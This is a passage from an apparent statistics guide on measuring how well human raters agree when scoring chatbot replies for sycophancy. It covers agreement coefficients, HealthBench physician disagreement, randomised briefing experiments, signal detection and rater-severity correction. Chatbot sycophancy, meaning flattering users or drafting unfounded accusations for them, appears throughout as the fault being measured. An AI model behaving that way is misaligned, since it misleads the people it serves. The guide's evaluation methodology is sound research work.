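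The analyst chooses a measure of disagreement to suit the scale. For unordered categories, any mismatch counts as 1. If the points on the scale are equally far apart, disagreement is the squared difference between the two scores. If the points are ordered but have no fixed distances, disagreement depends on how many of the panel's scores lie between the two being compared.

When the gaps between scores are squared, the observed disagreement (Do) between Carla and Asha is 1. The average squared gap between any two of their 12 scores is 2.55, so alpha is 1 − 1/2.55 = 0.61. Alpha is also 0.61 when calculated for an ordered scale, but it is −0.22 when the scores are treated as unordered categories.

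The alpha of −0.22 differs from the plain kappa of −0.29, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes the two coefficients as equivalent for two raters with complete data. They are usually close, but alpha estimates chance agreement from both raters' pooled scores and corrects for small samples, whereas kappa uses each rater's own distribution of scores.

### The intraclass correlation

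The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies, has two main forms when the same raters score every reply:

consistency = item variance ÷ (item variance + residual variance)

absolute agreement = item variance ÷ (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Rater variance measures how much the raters' average scores differ, and only the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) includes it. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* (Mondal, Candel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate each variance component from mean squares.

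1. Average the two scores for each reply: 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 3.5. The variance of these averages is 1.1. Multiplying by the number of raters gives a mean square for replies of 2.2.
2. Take the raters' averages, 2.5 and 3.5. Their variance is 0.5. Multiplying by the number of replies gives a mean square for raters of 3.
3. Remove each reply's average and each rater's average from the scores. Nothing remains, so the residual mean square is 0.
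4. Item variance is (2.2 − 0) ÷ 2 = 1.1, and rater variance is (3 − 0) ÷ 6 = 0.5.

Consistency is 1.1 ÷ 1.1 = 1, and absolute agreement is 1.1 ÷ 1.6 = 0.69.

James compares coefficients by the kind of data they suit. For a typical grading exercise, the choice looks like this:

| Data | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two raters, categories without an order | Cohen's kappa, plus agreement on each category |
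| Two raters, ordered scale | Weighted kappa |
| More than two raters or missing scores | Krippendorff's alpha |
| The same raters score everything, and only the ranking matters | ICC for consistency |
| The same raters score everything, and the level of the scores matters | ICC for absolute agreement |

Both forms of the ICC assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024) describes extended weighted kappas for ordered scales, which an analyst who doubts this assumption can use with more than two raters. If a different set of raters scores each reply, neither form of the ICC applies. A third form fits that design, but it can't separate rater severity from other error.

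### Why one figure can hide a one-point shift

Suppose Dan scores the same six replies 2, 1, 1, 4, 5 and 2. He also differs from Carla by one point on every reply, but he is higher on three replies and lower on the other three.

| Measure | Carla and Asha | Carla and Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared gaps) | 0.61 | 0.71 |
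| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| ICC, consistency | 1 | 0.68 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average difference from Carla | +1 | 0 |

Absolute agreement is 0.69 for one pair and 0.72 for the other. An organiser who reports only these figures can't tell that Asha's scores differ from Carla's by a constant amount, while Dan's differ in no consistent direction. Reporting only the correlation is worse, because it suggests that Carla and Asha are interchangeable. But if a score of 3 or more counts as sycophantic, Carla flags three of the six replies and Asha flags five.

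The remedy depends on the kind of disagreement. Subtracting a point from each of Asha's scores would make them match Carla's exactly, although this wouldn't show who was right. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't make Dan's scores match Carla's.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both forms of the ICC, consistency and absolute agreement, when raters differ systematically. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, at least one rater scores systematically higher or lower than the others. For Carla and Dan, absolute agreement is slightly higher than consistency, which is impossible for the true values but can happen when they are estimated from a few replies. The average difference between raters should also be reported, because it shows which rater scores higher and by how many points.

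There is no general rule for how high a coefficient should be. Kowalska and colleagues call the usual cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, and their kappa of 0.18 counts as "slight" agreement on one published scale and "poor" on two others. James recommends giving a confidence interval with every coefficient, but an interval based on six replies would be very wide.

Even a high coefficient does not guarantee that the scores can be used as an answer key. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example. If human raters label 100 items and get 90 right, an automatic grader that gets all 100 right will match 90 of the labels. Another grader that repeats the raters' ten mistakes and adds ten of its own will also match 90, but get only 80 right.

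### Separating directional from random disagreement

For two raters who scored the same replies, the calculation is short:

average squared gap = (average difference)² + variance of the differences

The average squared gap is 1 for both pairs in the table. For Carla and Asha, it comes entirely from the average difference between their scores (1² + 0), while for Carla and Dan, it comes entirely from the variance of the differences (0² + 1).

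Pass-or-fail scores need a different calculation. The examiners of the dogs' left eyes disagreed seven times, and the first examiner passed the dog in six of those cases. McNemar's test, which checks whether such a split is more uneven than chance would produce, gives a p-value of 0.059. This suggests that the first examiner was more lenient, but the evidence is weak, and seven disagreements are too few to settle the matter.

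To study the effect of familiarity, the organiser should compare averages by rater before comparing them by group. Suppose Asha and Ben, who know the subject, average 3.5 and 3.3 on a set of chatbot replies, while Carla and Dan, who don't, average 2.7 and 2.5. The familiar pair scores 0.8 points higher, and the members of each pair are close together. The gap between the pairs would also be 0.8 if the four averages were 3.9, 2.9, 3.0 and 2.2, but Ben would then score lower than Carla, and he and Asha would differ by 1.0, more than the two groups do. In that case, the gap might only mean that Asha is unusually lenient on chatbots.

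It also helps to compare agreement within and between groups, because averages can't show whether two groups rank the replies differently. *Measuring intergroup agreement and disagreement* (Panda, Paranjpe and Gore, 2018) describes a simple measure of agreement between groups, which is the average kappa across all pairs with one rater from each group. Asha's panel has four such pairs: Asha and Carla, Asha and Dan, Ben and Carla, and Ben and Dan.

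Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turn the comparison into a ratio. They developed it to study how people of different ages, genders and ethnic groups judge the safety of chatbot conversations, but it works for any grouping:

group association = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

If alpha is 0.60 between Asha and Ben, and the equivalent coefficient between those two and Carla and Dan is 0.40, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that Asha agrees with Ben no more than with Carla or Dan. The ratio is unreliable when agreement is near zero, because coefficients as small as 0.02 and 0.01 still give a ratio of 2, and it is meaningless when either coefficient is negative. It also doesn't show which group scores higher.

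Prabhakaran and colleagues test whether a ratio could be due to chance by randomly reassigning the group labels among the raters many times and recalculating it. This is safer than a test that treats every score as independent, because one harsh rater can lower hundreds of scores. Four raters are too few to establish much this way, because there are only six ways to label two of them as familiar. If Asha and Ben are the two highest scorers, two of those six labelings would produce a difference between the groups at least as large as the observed one, in one direction or the other. Having the same four people score more replies wouldn't change this. With four raters in each group, there are 70 possible labelings, so the most extreme split in either direction has a probability of about 3%.

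### Splitting the variance into parts

A larger exercise can separate all the sources of disagreement at once. The method, known as generalizability theory, divides the variance of the scores into parts that correspond to the parts of a single score:

total variance = item + rater + rater-by-item + residual

| Part | Source of the variation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Some replies have more of the property | Everyone scores the complaint draft above an honest reply |
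| Rater | Some raters are more severe | Asha is a point higher on everything |
| Rater-by-item | Raters react differently to particular replies | Ben reacts strongly to replies about office conflict |
| Residual | The same rater would give a different score another time | Dan hesitates between 3 and 4 |

If a panel scores several criteria, the differences in difficulty between them form a further part.

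Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with simulated data in which three human raters score 120 short texts from 0 to 5. Differences between the texts account for 0.871 of the variance in scores (62%), differences in rater severity for 0.145 (10%), and raters' reactions to particular texts, together with chance, for 0.391 (28%). One rater's scores have a consistency of 0.69 and an absolute agreement of 0.62. Averaging three raters' scores raises these figures to 0.87 and 0.83, because it divides all the variance except that between texts by three.

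Each rater scored each text only once, so raters' reactions to the texts can't be separated from chance. To separate them, an organiser could have each rater score some of the texts again after enough time has passed for them to forget their first scores.

Kishore fits the model with lme4, a free package for the statistics program R. For a simple panel, the formula is `score ~ 1 + (1|reply) + (1|rater)`. Adding a term for familiarity splits the variation between raters into the gap between familiar and unfamiliar raters and the differences in severity within each group. Adding a familiarity-by-reply term captures reactions to particular replies that familiar raters share. If Asha and Ben score flattering replies higher than Carla and Dan do, and honest ones lower, the two groups might have the same average even though this shared reaction is large.

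Small panels give very imprecise estimates of how much raters differ in severity. In Kishore's simulation with three language models as raters, the estimated variance in severity is 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. An organiser with three or four raters should report each rater's average score and not rely on an estimate of how much raters differ in general.

### What physicians disagree about in HealthBench

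*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) applied this approach to physicians' ratings from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well chatbots answer medical questions. The physicians read a conversation and a reply, then decide whether the reply meets a given criterion. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply judged on one criterion.

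Nearly all cases had exactly two physician graders, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because they marked the criterion as met in 77% of their judgments, two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36.

| Source | Share of the variance in judgments |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
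| Left over | 81.8% |

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the whole 81.8% to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to chance. However, their model has no term for the quality of each reply, so the 81.8% also includes differences between cases that physicians agree about. A kappa of 0.36 implies that two physicians judging the same case share about 36% of the variance. The criterion accounts for 16 of those percentage points, which leaves about 20 for agreed differences between cases. Subtracting those 20 points from the 81.8% is a rough correction, but it would still leave roughly 60% of the variance to reactions and chance, far more than to any other source.

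No physician judged the same case twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement between physicians is chance. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with ambiguous abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent when grading chatbots, a good deal of the disagreement between two of them would also appear if one physician graded the same case twice.

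The physicians' 2.4%, though small, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often they mark a criterion as met. On comparable cases, roughly two thirds of physicians would mark between 69% and 82% of criteria as met. If one physician grades one chatbot and a colleague grades another, a difference in the graders' severity alone could produce a gap of several points between the chatbots. Severity matters more for comparing chatbots than for explaining why two physicians disagree on a case. Removing the seven most unusual physicians' judgments lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

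Differences in severity were a bigger problem among the three psychiatrists who graded mental health replies, but Jafari and colleagues had chosen them because they differed from one another. HealthBench is probably a better guide to a large pool of physicians making yes-or-no judgments.

The criterion accounts for 15.8% of the variance in whether a reply passes, but only 4% to 7% of the variance in whether physicians disagree. Some criteria are much harder to meet than others but not much more disputed. Borgohain and Mariathas also found that evaluative wording in a criterion explained only about 1% of disagreement. Wording seems to have mattered more in a school test that NCIEA describes. The revised rubric replaced "thorough and accurate explanation" with the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind improved agreement by up to 30%. HealthBench's criteria may have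 had less room for improvement because physicians had already agreed on them.

### Why the test of specialty was weak

Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether physicians disagree more or less when they judge cases in their own specialty, and found no detectable effect (p = 0.40). This test is their study's closest measure of familiarity, but the result is poor evidence that familiarity makes no difference.

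Borgohain and Mariathas had no record of each physician's specialty, so they inferred it from the cases that physician had graded. A language model assigned a specialty to every conversation, and they gave each physician the most common specialty among that physician's other cases. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases belonged to the inferred specialty. About two fifths of all the conversations were about family or internal medicine, so this method could easily have classified a heart surgeon who graded a typical mix of cases as a family doctor. Random errors like this make a real effect look smaller, and Borgohain and Mariathas call the test underpowered.

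The test also measured only whether physicians disagreed, not who was stricter. In the grant competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied, evaluators who knew a subject well gave lower scores, but their scores were not more scattered. A similar effect among physicians might hardly show up in the rate of disagreement. To look for it, an organiser would need to know each physician's actual specialty and compare how often specialists and other physicians pass the same replies.

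### Borderline replies and missing context

Physicians mostly agreed about replies that were clearly good or clearly bad, and disagreed about those in between. Small differences in severity would produce this pattern. Suppose one physician passes a reply if it covers 60% of the necessary advice, and another requires 70%. They will agree about a reply that covers 95% and one that covers 20%, but not about one that covers 65%.

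Part of this pattern comes from how quality was measured. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated a reply's quality from how often physicians passed it, and when two physicians split on a case, its pass rate is 50% by definition. They therefore repeated the analysis, leaving each case out of its own quality estimate. The pattern remained, but it explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement, down from 8.3%.

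The mix of replies can change an agreement coefficient even if the raters stay the same. A panel that scores mostly blatant flattery and plainly honest replies will look more reliable than one that scores replies like the complaint draft. Coefficients from two panels are comparable only if the panels scored the same or similar replies.

Missing information was more clearly linked to disagreement. Other physicians had already sorted some of the conversations by whether the right answer was uncertain, and why.

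| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing or ambiguous information multiplied the odds of disagreement between physicians by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Physicians can apparently agree on how a chatbot should handle a question with no settled medical answer. They find it harder to agree when they don't know, for example, the patient's age or other medications, perhaps because each fills the gap with a different assumption.

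This comparison is observational. Raters may also judge conversations with missing details on different criteria, such as whether the chatbot asked a follow-up question, and they disagreed more than average on criteria of that kind. The categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain if the missing details were supplied.

If the user never gave the details, the rubric should specify what a good reply does without them. Showing raters the whole conversation doesn't help in that case, and adding the details for them would make the reply look worse or better than it was. For the team lead's complaint, the rubric could require raters to treat the sabotage as unproven unless the conversation contains evidence for it. Otherwise Carla may give the draft a 2 because she assumes the team lead has proof, and Asha may give it a 4 because she assumes the team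 lead has none.

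## Testing whether familiarity caused a difference in scores

Asha and Ben may score replies higher for sycophancy than Carla and Dan do because they have read papers on flattery. But they chose to read those papers, and people who seek them out may already have disliked flattery. An experiment that randomly assigns what each rater reads can separate these explanations, but measuring the gap more precisely can't.

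### A randomised design

1. Define the familiarity. "Knowing about sycophancy" is too vague to test, but "having just read this 1,500-word summary of the research" is specific enough.
2. Write a neutral text of the same length, for example on the cooling of data centres. Without it, the briefed raters would also differ from the others in having spent ten minutes preparing. Both groups need the same rubric and scored examples, or the test will compare two sets of instructions.
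3. Ask about earlier reading, then assign raters to the two texts at random. If a few already know the literature well, randomise them separately so that they don't all land in one group.
4. Have both groups score the same replies, each rater in a different random order. Include planted cases, which are replies that somebody wrote to be clearly sycophantic or clearly clean under the rubric. These are anchor items, so they can also help to correct scores later.
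5. Hide the hypothesis. Raters shouldn't learn that the texts differ until they have finished, and the two groups shouldn't discuss the task.
6. Fix the analysis before any scores arrive. Wharton's *Guidelines for Stat Power Sample Size* (2021) advises researchers to choose both the smallest effect they want to detect and the statistical test before collecting data. The plan should also specify the main comparison and the grounds for excluding a rater.

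Morabito and colleagues used several of these steps in an experiment that gave people exaggerated or understated descriptions of a language model. Participants had to pass a three-question check after reading the description. The team removed and replaced ten participants before analysing any results, without looking at which description each had read. A researcher who knows which group each person is in can too easily find reasons to exclude people whose answers don't fit the hypothesis.

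The team also varied how inaccurate the description was. People's opinion of the model rose more with use when the description had understated it more. An organiser could similarly give a third group half of the briefing and see whether their scores fall between those of the other two groups.

Another useful group would read about a different chatbot fault, such as inventing references. If these raters also gave higher sycophancy scores, the cause might be reading any criticism of chatbots rather than learning about sycophancy.

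The experiment measures the effect of ten minutes of reading. The result may not apply to raters who have studied sycophancy for years, because they have also seen many more examples and argued about them with colleagues.

### Why both groups should score the same replies

Nobody knows exactly how sycophantic an ordinary reply is, but the comparison doesn't require it. Subtracting Carla's score from Asha's on one criterion of the same reply gives:

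difference = (Carla's severity − Asha's severity) + (Asha's reaction − Carla's reaction) + difference in chance errors

The reply's quality and the criterion's difficulty are the same for both groups, so they can't explain a difference in scores. With random assignment and enough raters, the two groups would have had about the same average severity and reactions without the briefing. A gap too large for chance is therefore evidence that the briefing changed their severity or reactions.

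If the groups scored different replies, one group might have received worse ones. Assigning replies at random prevents a consistent bias but leaves more noise than having both groups score the same replies. Boudreau and colleagues reduced the standard error of the gap between outsiders and specialists from 0.12 to 0.10 by comparing only scores of the same proposal, and the gap did not change.

When there are too many replies for every rater to score, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, suggest dividing both raters and replies into sets and giving each set of raters a different set of replies. If each rater can score 15 replies, 30 raters split into three sets of ten can cover 45 replies instead of 15. Each set of raters must include briefed and unbriefed raters, so that both groups score every reply.

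### When nobody can assign the familiarity

An organiser can't randomly turn some raters into nurses. The next best approach is to allocate replies at random, measure how close each one is to each rater's field, and compare raters on the same reply. Boudreau and colleagues used this regression:

score = b × distance + proposal term + evaluator term + error

The proposal term accounts for each proposal's quality and the evaluator term for each evaluator's severity, so b measures the effect of distance. The team calculated distance by treating the two sets of index terms as lists of coordinates and measuring the angle between them. The angle is zero if the lists contain the same terms in the same proportions, and 90 degrees if they have no terms in common.

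The principle also works with just two fields. Suppose nurses and lawyers all score the same medical and legal replies. (The averages are invented.)

| | Medical replies | Legal replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Lawyers | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Nurses minus lawyers | +0.6 | −0.4 |

If familiarity has the same effect in both fields, it raises scores by 0.5 points, half the distance between +0.6 and −0.4. Nurses also give scores 0.1 points higher in general, which is the average of those two figures. Comparing the groups on medical replies alone would have given 0.6, the sum of the two effects.

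This approach requires the same rater's familiarity to vary between replies. Asha has read about sycophancy whichever reply she is scoring, so her rater term would combine the effect of her reading with her usual severity. For the same reason, Boudreau and colleagues had to drop their simple distinction between specialists and outsiders once they gave every evaluator a separate term.

For raters like Asha, the organiser can only compare different people, and Judd and colleagues warn that non-random groups generally bias the result. The organiser can record and adjust for other likely differences, such as how often raters use chatbots, but can't adjust for unrecorded ones.

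Such a comparison is more convincing when it tests a specific prediction. If Asha learned from ELEPHANT to count sympathy as sycophancy, she should score sympathetic replies higher than Carla does, but not other replies. A general dislike of chatbots would raise her scores for both kinds of reply.

### A general shift or a specific one

Once the scores are in, a regression can show whether the briefing affected all replies or only some:

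score = b0 + b1 × briefed + b2 × planted + b3 × briefed × planted + rater term + reply term + error

"Briefed" is 1 for raters who read the briefing and 0 for the others. "Planted" is 1 for the replies written to be sycophantic and 0 for the clean ones. Suppose the averages are:

| | Clean replies | Sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Unbriefed raters | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Briefed raters | 2.3 | 4.2 |

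The briefing raised scores for clean replies from 1.8 to 2.3, so b1 is 0.5. It raised scores for sycophantic replies from 3.4 to 4.2, an increase of 0.8, so the interaction, b3, is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Most of the effect is therefore a general increase in scores, with some improvement in telling the two kinds of reply apart. The briefing would have raised all scores equally if b3 were zero, and only those of sycophantic replies, which should be high, if b1 were zero and b3 positive.

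The analyst can look for an effect confined to certain criteria by replacing "planted" with the criterion. Including a criterion that the briefing shouldn't affect, such as grammar, provides a useful check. If the briefed raters also become harsher about grammar, they have probably become more critical in general. The plan should name the criteria of interest, because testing ten unrelated criteria at the usual 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

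In lme4, the formula is `score ~ briefed * planted + (planted | rater) + (briefed | reply)`. The terms in brackets allow raters to differ in how sharply they separate the two kinds of reply, and allow the briefing's effect to vary between replies. Judd and colleagues recommend codes centred on zero, such as −0.5 and 0.5, instead of 0 and 1. With those codes, b1 becomes the briefing's average effect across the two kinds of reply, which is 0.65 in this example, and b3 stays at 0.3.

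### Better detection or greater readiness to flag

In many exercises, raters only decide whether to flag a reply as sycophantic. Suppose unbriefed raters flag 50% of the sycophantic replies and 10% of the clean ones, while briefed raters flag 80% and 30%. The higher rate on sycophantic replies doesn't by itself show that the briefing made raters much better at detecting sycophancy, because they also flag more of the clean replies.

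An organiser who had planted only sycophantic replies would have missed this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test only one kind of item.

Signal detection theory separates a rater's ability to tell the two kinds of reply apart from their readiness to flag. It assumes that each reply gives the rater an impression of how sycophantic it is, and that the rater flags the reply if this impression is above some threshold. Impressions vary, so a clean reply can occasionally seem worse than a sycophantic one. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas for both quantities:

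d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] ÷ 2

The hit rate is the share of sycophantic replies that a rater flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean replies that the rater flags. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 10% gives −1.28, 80% gives 0.84 and 30% gives −0.52.

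D-prime measures sensitivity as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that sycophantic and clean replies make. A value of 0 means the rater can't tell them apart. The criterion is the position of the rater's threshold for flagging a reply, relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive value means the rater is reluctant to flag and a negative one means the rater flags readily, although some authors reverse the sign.

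| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbriefed | 50% | 10% | 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 | −(0 − 1.28) ÷ 2 = 0.64 |
| Briefed | 80% | 30% | 0.84 − (−0.52) = 1.37 | −(0.84 − 0.52) ÷ 2 = −0.16 |

(The figures come from unrounded values of z.)

Briefed and unbriefed raters had nearly the same sensitivity (d-prime), but the briefed raters' threshold for flagging a reply was 0.8 standard deviations lower. If the unbriefed raters had kept their d-prime of 1.28 and used the briefed raters' threshold, they would have flagged 79% of the sycophantic replies. With their own threshold and the briefed raters' d-prime, they would have flagged only 52%. Nearly all of the rise from 50% to 80% therefore comes from briefed raters being more willing to flag replies.

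Sensitivity changed little. Under the same assumptions, if raters saw one sycophantic and one clean reply side by side, unbriefed raters would pick out the sycophantic one about 82% of the time and briefed raters about 83%.

Simpler measures can be misleading here. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate shows a sizeable apparent improvement, from 40 to 50 percentage points. But Stanislaw and Todorov point out that this measure, like the percentage of correct answers, depends on both sensitivity and readiness to flag.

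Real training can have a similar effect. In *He's guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) used signal detection to study how training and experience affect judgments of whether someone is lying. Neither made people better at telling truth from lies, but both appeared to make them more likely to judge a statement deceptive. Researchers still disagree about whether misinformation games such as Bad News have this effect, according to *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*.

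Whether a lower threshold leads to more mistakes depends on how common sycophancy is. In the example, if half of the replies are sycophantic, briefed raters make fewer mistakes than unbriefed ones (25% against 30%). But if only 10 in 100 replies are sycophantic, briefed raters flag 8 of them along with 27 clean ones, while unbriefed raters flag 5 along with 9 clean ones. The briefed raters would report a sycophancy rate of 35%, three and a half times the true rate.

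According to Stanislaw and Todorov, radiologists were told to use both thresholds, first examining all X-rays with a low one and then re-examining the suspicious ones with a high one. Briefed raters could likewise mark every reply that might be sycophantic, and a second group could then check those replies against the rubric.

### Calculating the measures from real scores

The analyst should calculate d-prime and the criterion for each rater, then compare the two groups' averages. Pooling everyone's answers first can distort the result if raters have very different thresholds. However, a single rater's d-prime is imprecise. With 50 sycophantic and 50 clean replies, its standard error in this example is about 0.3, far larger than the 0.08 difference between the groups.

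The formulas fail if a rater flags all the sycophantic replies or none of the clean ones, because a share of 100% or 0% has no finite z. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number flagged and 1 to the total for each kind of reply. A rater who flags none of 25 clean replies then gets a false-alarm rate of 0.5 ÷ 26, or about 2%. If many raters need this correction, the planted cases are probably too easy or too few.

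D-prime is independent of the threshold only if raters' impressions of both kinds of reply follow bell curves with the same spread. An analyst can test this with scores from 1 to 5, but not with yes-or-no answers. The analyst treats "2 or more", "3 or more", "4 or more" and "5" as four thresholds and calculates a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each. If the spreads are equal, plotting the z values of the hit rates against those of the false-alarm rates should give roughly a straight line with a slope of 1.

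All of this depends on the planted cases being labeled correctly. The labels can't come from the panel's majority verdict, because if most raters have read the briefing, the briefing will shift the majority too. Resnick and colleagues prove that no panel of any size can guarantee the same result as scoring against the true answers, so a larger panel wouldn't solve the problem.

Planted cases work well when written in pairs. One version of the reply to the team lead could draft the complaint as if the sabotage were a fact, and the other could draft it while stating that the motive is unknown. If the versions are otherwise alike, raters can't separate them by length or tone. As with other anchor items, whoever wrote the briefing shouldn't write them, because raters might just recognise the briefing's examples.

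### How many raters the test needs

The necessary number of raters depends mainly on how much raters differ from one another. Suppose their average scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, individual scores have a further 1 point of noise, and the organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 points between the groups. If everyone scores the same replies, the approximate formula is:

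raters per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (rater variance + noise variance ÷ replies) ÷ difference²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, known as power. With 25 replies, the formula gives 15.7 × (0.25 + 1/25) ÷ 0.25 = 18.2, or 19 raters per group. With 100 replies, it gives 16.3, or 17 raters per group.

| Replies | Rater variance | Noise variance ÷ replies | Raters per group | Scores to collect |
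|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 22 | 440 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 19 | 950 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 17 | 3,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 16 | 32,000 |

Going from 25 to 100 replies reduces the total number of raters needed by only four but requires more than three times as many scores. Extra replies average out the noise in each rater's scores but not the differences in harshness between raters, and a small group may contain too many harsh raters by chance. With four raters per group, the chance of detecting the difference would be below 30% even with an unlimited number of replies.

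The formula slightly underestimates how many raters small groups need, so it's sensible to add one to each group. The target difference affects the number much more. Detecting a difference of 0.25 points instead of 0.5 would take four times as many raters, or 73 per group with 25 replies.

The calculation assumes that the briefing changes the scores of all replies equally. If its effect varies between replies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the organiser wants a conclusion that also holds for other replies, the test needs 27 raters per group with 25 replies, or 18 per group with 100 replies. With seven or fewer replies, no number of raters would be enough. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that conventional power calculations are wrong in such cases because they ignore variation between items. Judd and colleagues offer a free online calculator that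 accounts for this variation.

The final analysis must also account for each rater giving many scores. With 19 raters per group each scoring 25 replies, treating the 950 scores as independent would produce a "significant" effect about 40% of the time even if the briefing did nothing. The simplest safe test is to average each rater's scores and compare the 19 averages in one group with the 19 in the other.

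The briefing may have had an effect even if the result isn't significant. If the two groups in this example had identical averages, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about −0.35 to +0.35 points.

An organiser with few raters can have everyone score one set of replies before reading their group's text and another set afterwards, then compare how much the two groups' scores changed. This removes the effect of each rater's usual severity. With 25 replies in each set, about six raters per group would be enough if severity stayed constant and the briefing affected everyone equally. Neither is likely to be exactly true, so the organiser should plan for more raters.

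The first session may also help raters guess what the study is about, and the second set of replies may be harder than the first. Half the raters in each group should therefore score the sets in the opposite order. The order can affect results. In Seabrooke and colleagues' Bad News study, players who had the same order as in an earlier experiment became more suspicious, although players overall showed no change.

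### Signs that the test has failed

| Warning sign | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| One group uses chatbots more or had read more beforehand | Something other than the briefing may have caused the gap |
| More raters drop out of one group | The remaining raters may no longer be comparable |
| Briefed raters do no better on a short quiz about sycophancy | The groups may hardly differ in familiarity |
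| Many raters guess the aim | They may give the scores they think the organiser wants |
| Average scores are close to 1 or 5 | Scores have little room to move |

Small random groups often differ somewhat by chance. If the plan names earlier reading and chatbot use as factors to adjust for, the organiser doesn't have to decide after seeing the results which imbalances matter.

The organiser should ask raters afterwards what they think the aim was, using an open question such as "What do you think this study was about?" before giving any explanation. An answer like "whether chatbots flatter people" is harmless, since everyone knew the task. An answer like "whether the article would make us stricter" is a problem, especially if briefed raters give it more often. Excluding only the raters who guessed the aim would make the groups less comparable, so it's better to report the results for everyone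 and check separately whether those raters scored differently.

A ceiling on the scale can make a general rise in scores look like a loss in raters' ability to tell the two kinds of reply apart. Suppose the briefing would raise every score by one point, but unbriefed raters already give sycophantic replies an average of 4.6 and clean replies an average of 2.0. With the briefing, the clean average rises to 3.0, but the sycophantic average can't exceed 5.0. The gap shrinks from 2.6 to at most 2.0, and the regression shows a negative interaction caused only by the scale's upper limit.

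Morabito and colleagues had a similar problem when they measured how closely people's finished work matched the model's wording. On the letter-writing task, the match was close to its maximum in every group, so the descriptions could hardly have made a visible difference. An organiser can check for this problem in advance by running a small pilot with unbriefed raters. If those raters already give most planted cases a 5, the organiser needs subtler cases.

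## Correcting scores for differences between raters

Harsh raters can reverse the ranking of two AI models if they grade more of one model's replies than the other's. Suppose model X's replies deserve an average of 3.4 out of 5 for helpfulness and model Y's deserve 3.0. Experts score every reply 0.8 points lower than other raters, who are right on average. If experts grade 80% of X's replies and 20% of Y's, the averages are:

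X: 3.4 − 80% × 0.8 = 2.76

Y: 3.0 − 20% × 0.8 = 2.84

Y now looks slightly better, and collecting more scores in the same way would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The size of the error depends on how unevenly the experts are spread:

observed gap = true gap − experts' extra severity × difference in expert share

Here that is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.08. The ranking reverses when the experts' share of X's replies exceeds their share of Y's by more than 50 percentage points. An organiser could cause this by accident, for example by testing X while the experts are available and Y a month later, when they are not.

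### Balanced assignment

The simplest remedy is to have experts grade the same share of each model's replies. If they grade half of each model's replies, X averages 3.0 and Y averages 2.6. Both averages are 0.4 too low, but the gap between them is correct.

Giving each rater the same share of each model's replies cancels the rater's general severity, but not their reactions to particular subjects. If Ben is especially hard on legal advice and happens to get model X's legal replies and model Y's recipes, X's score will still be too low compared with Y's. Having Ben rate both models' replies to the same questions solves both problems.

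Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested these designs on nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations by 13 professional translators. They repeatedly drew smaller simulated studies from the data and calculated, for each design, how often a second study would confirm every significant difference between systems found in the first. Giving the same rater all the systems' translations of a document roughly doubled this rate for English-German, compared with unrestricted assignment. Giving each rater an equal number of translations from every system, but from different documents, also raised the rate a lot, though generally by less.

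Balanced assignments matter even when the raters are trained professionals. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), raters' average scores varied by up to 20% around the mean for English-German and up to 30% for Chinese-English, even though each rater received about the same number of translated segments from every system.

### Subtracting each rater's average

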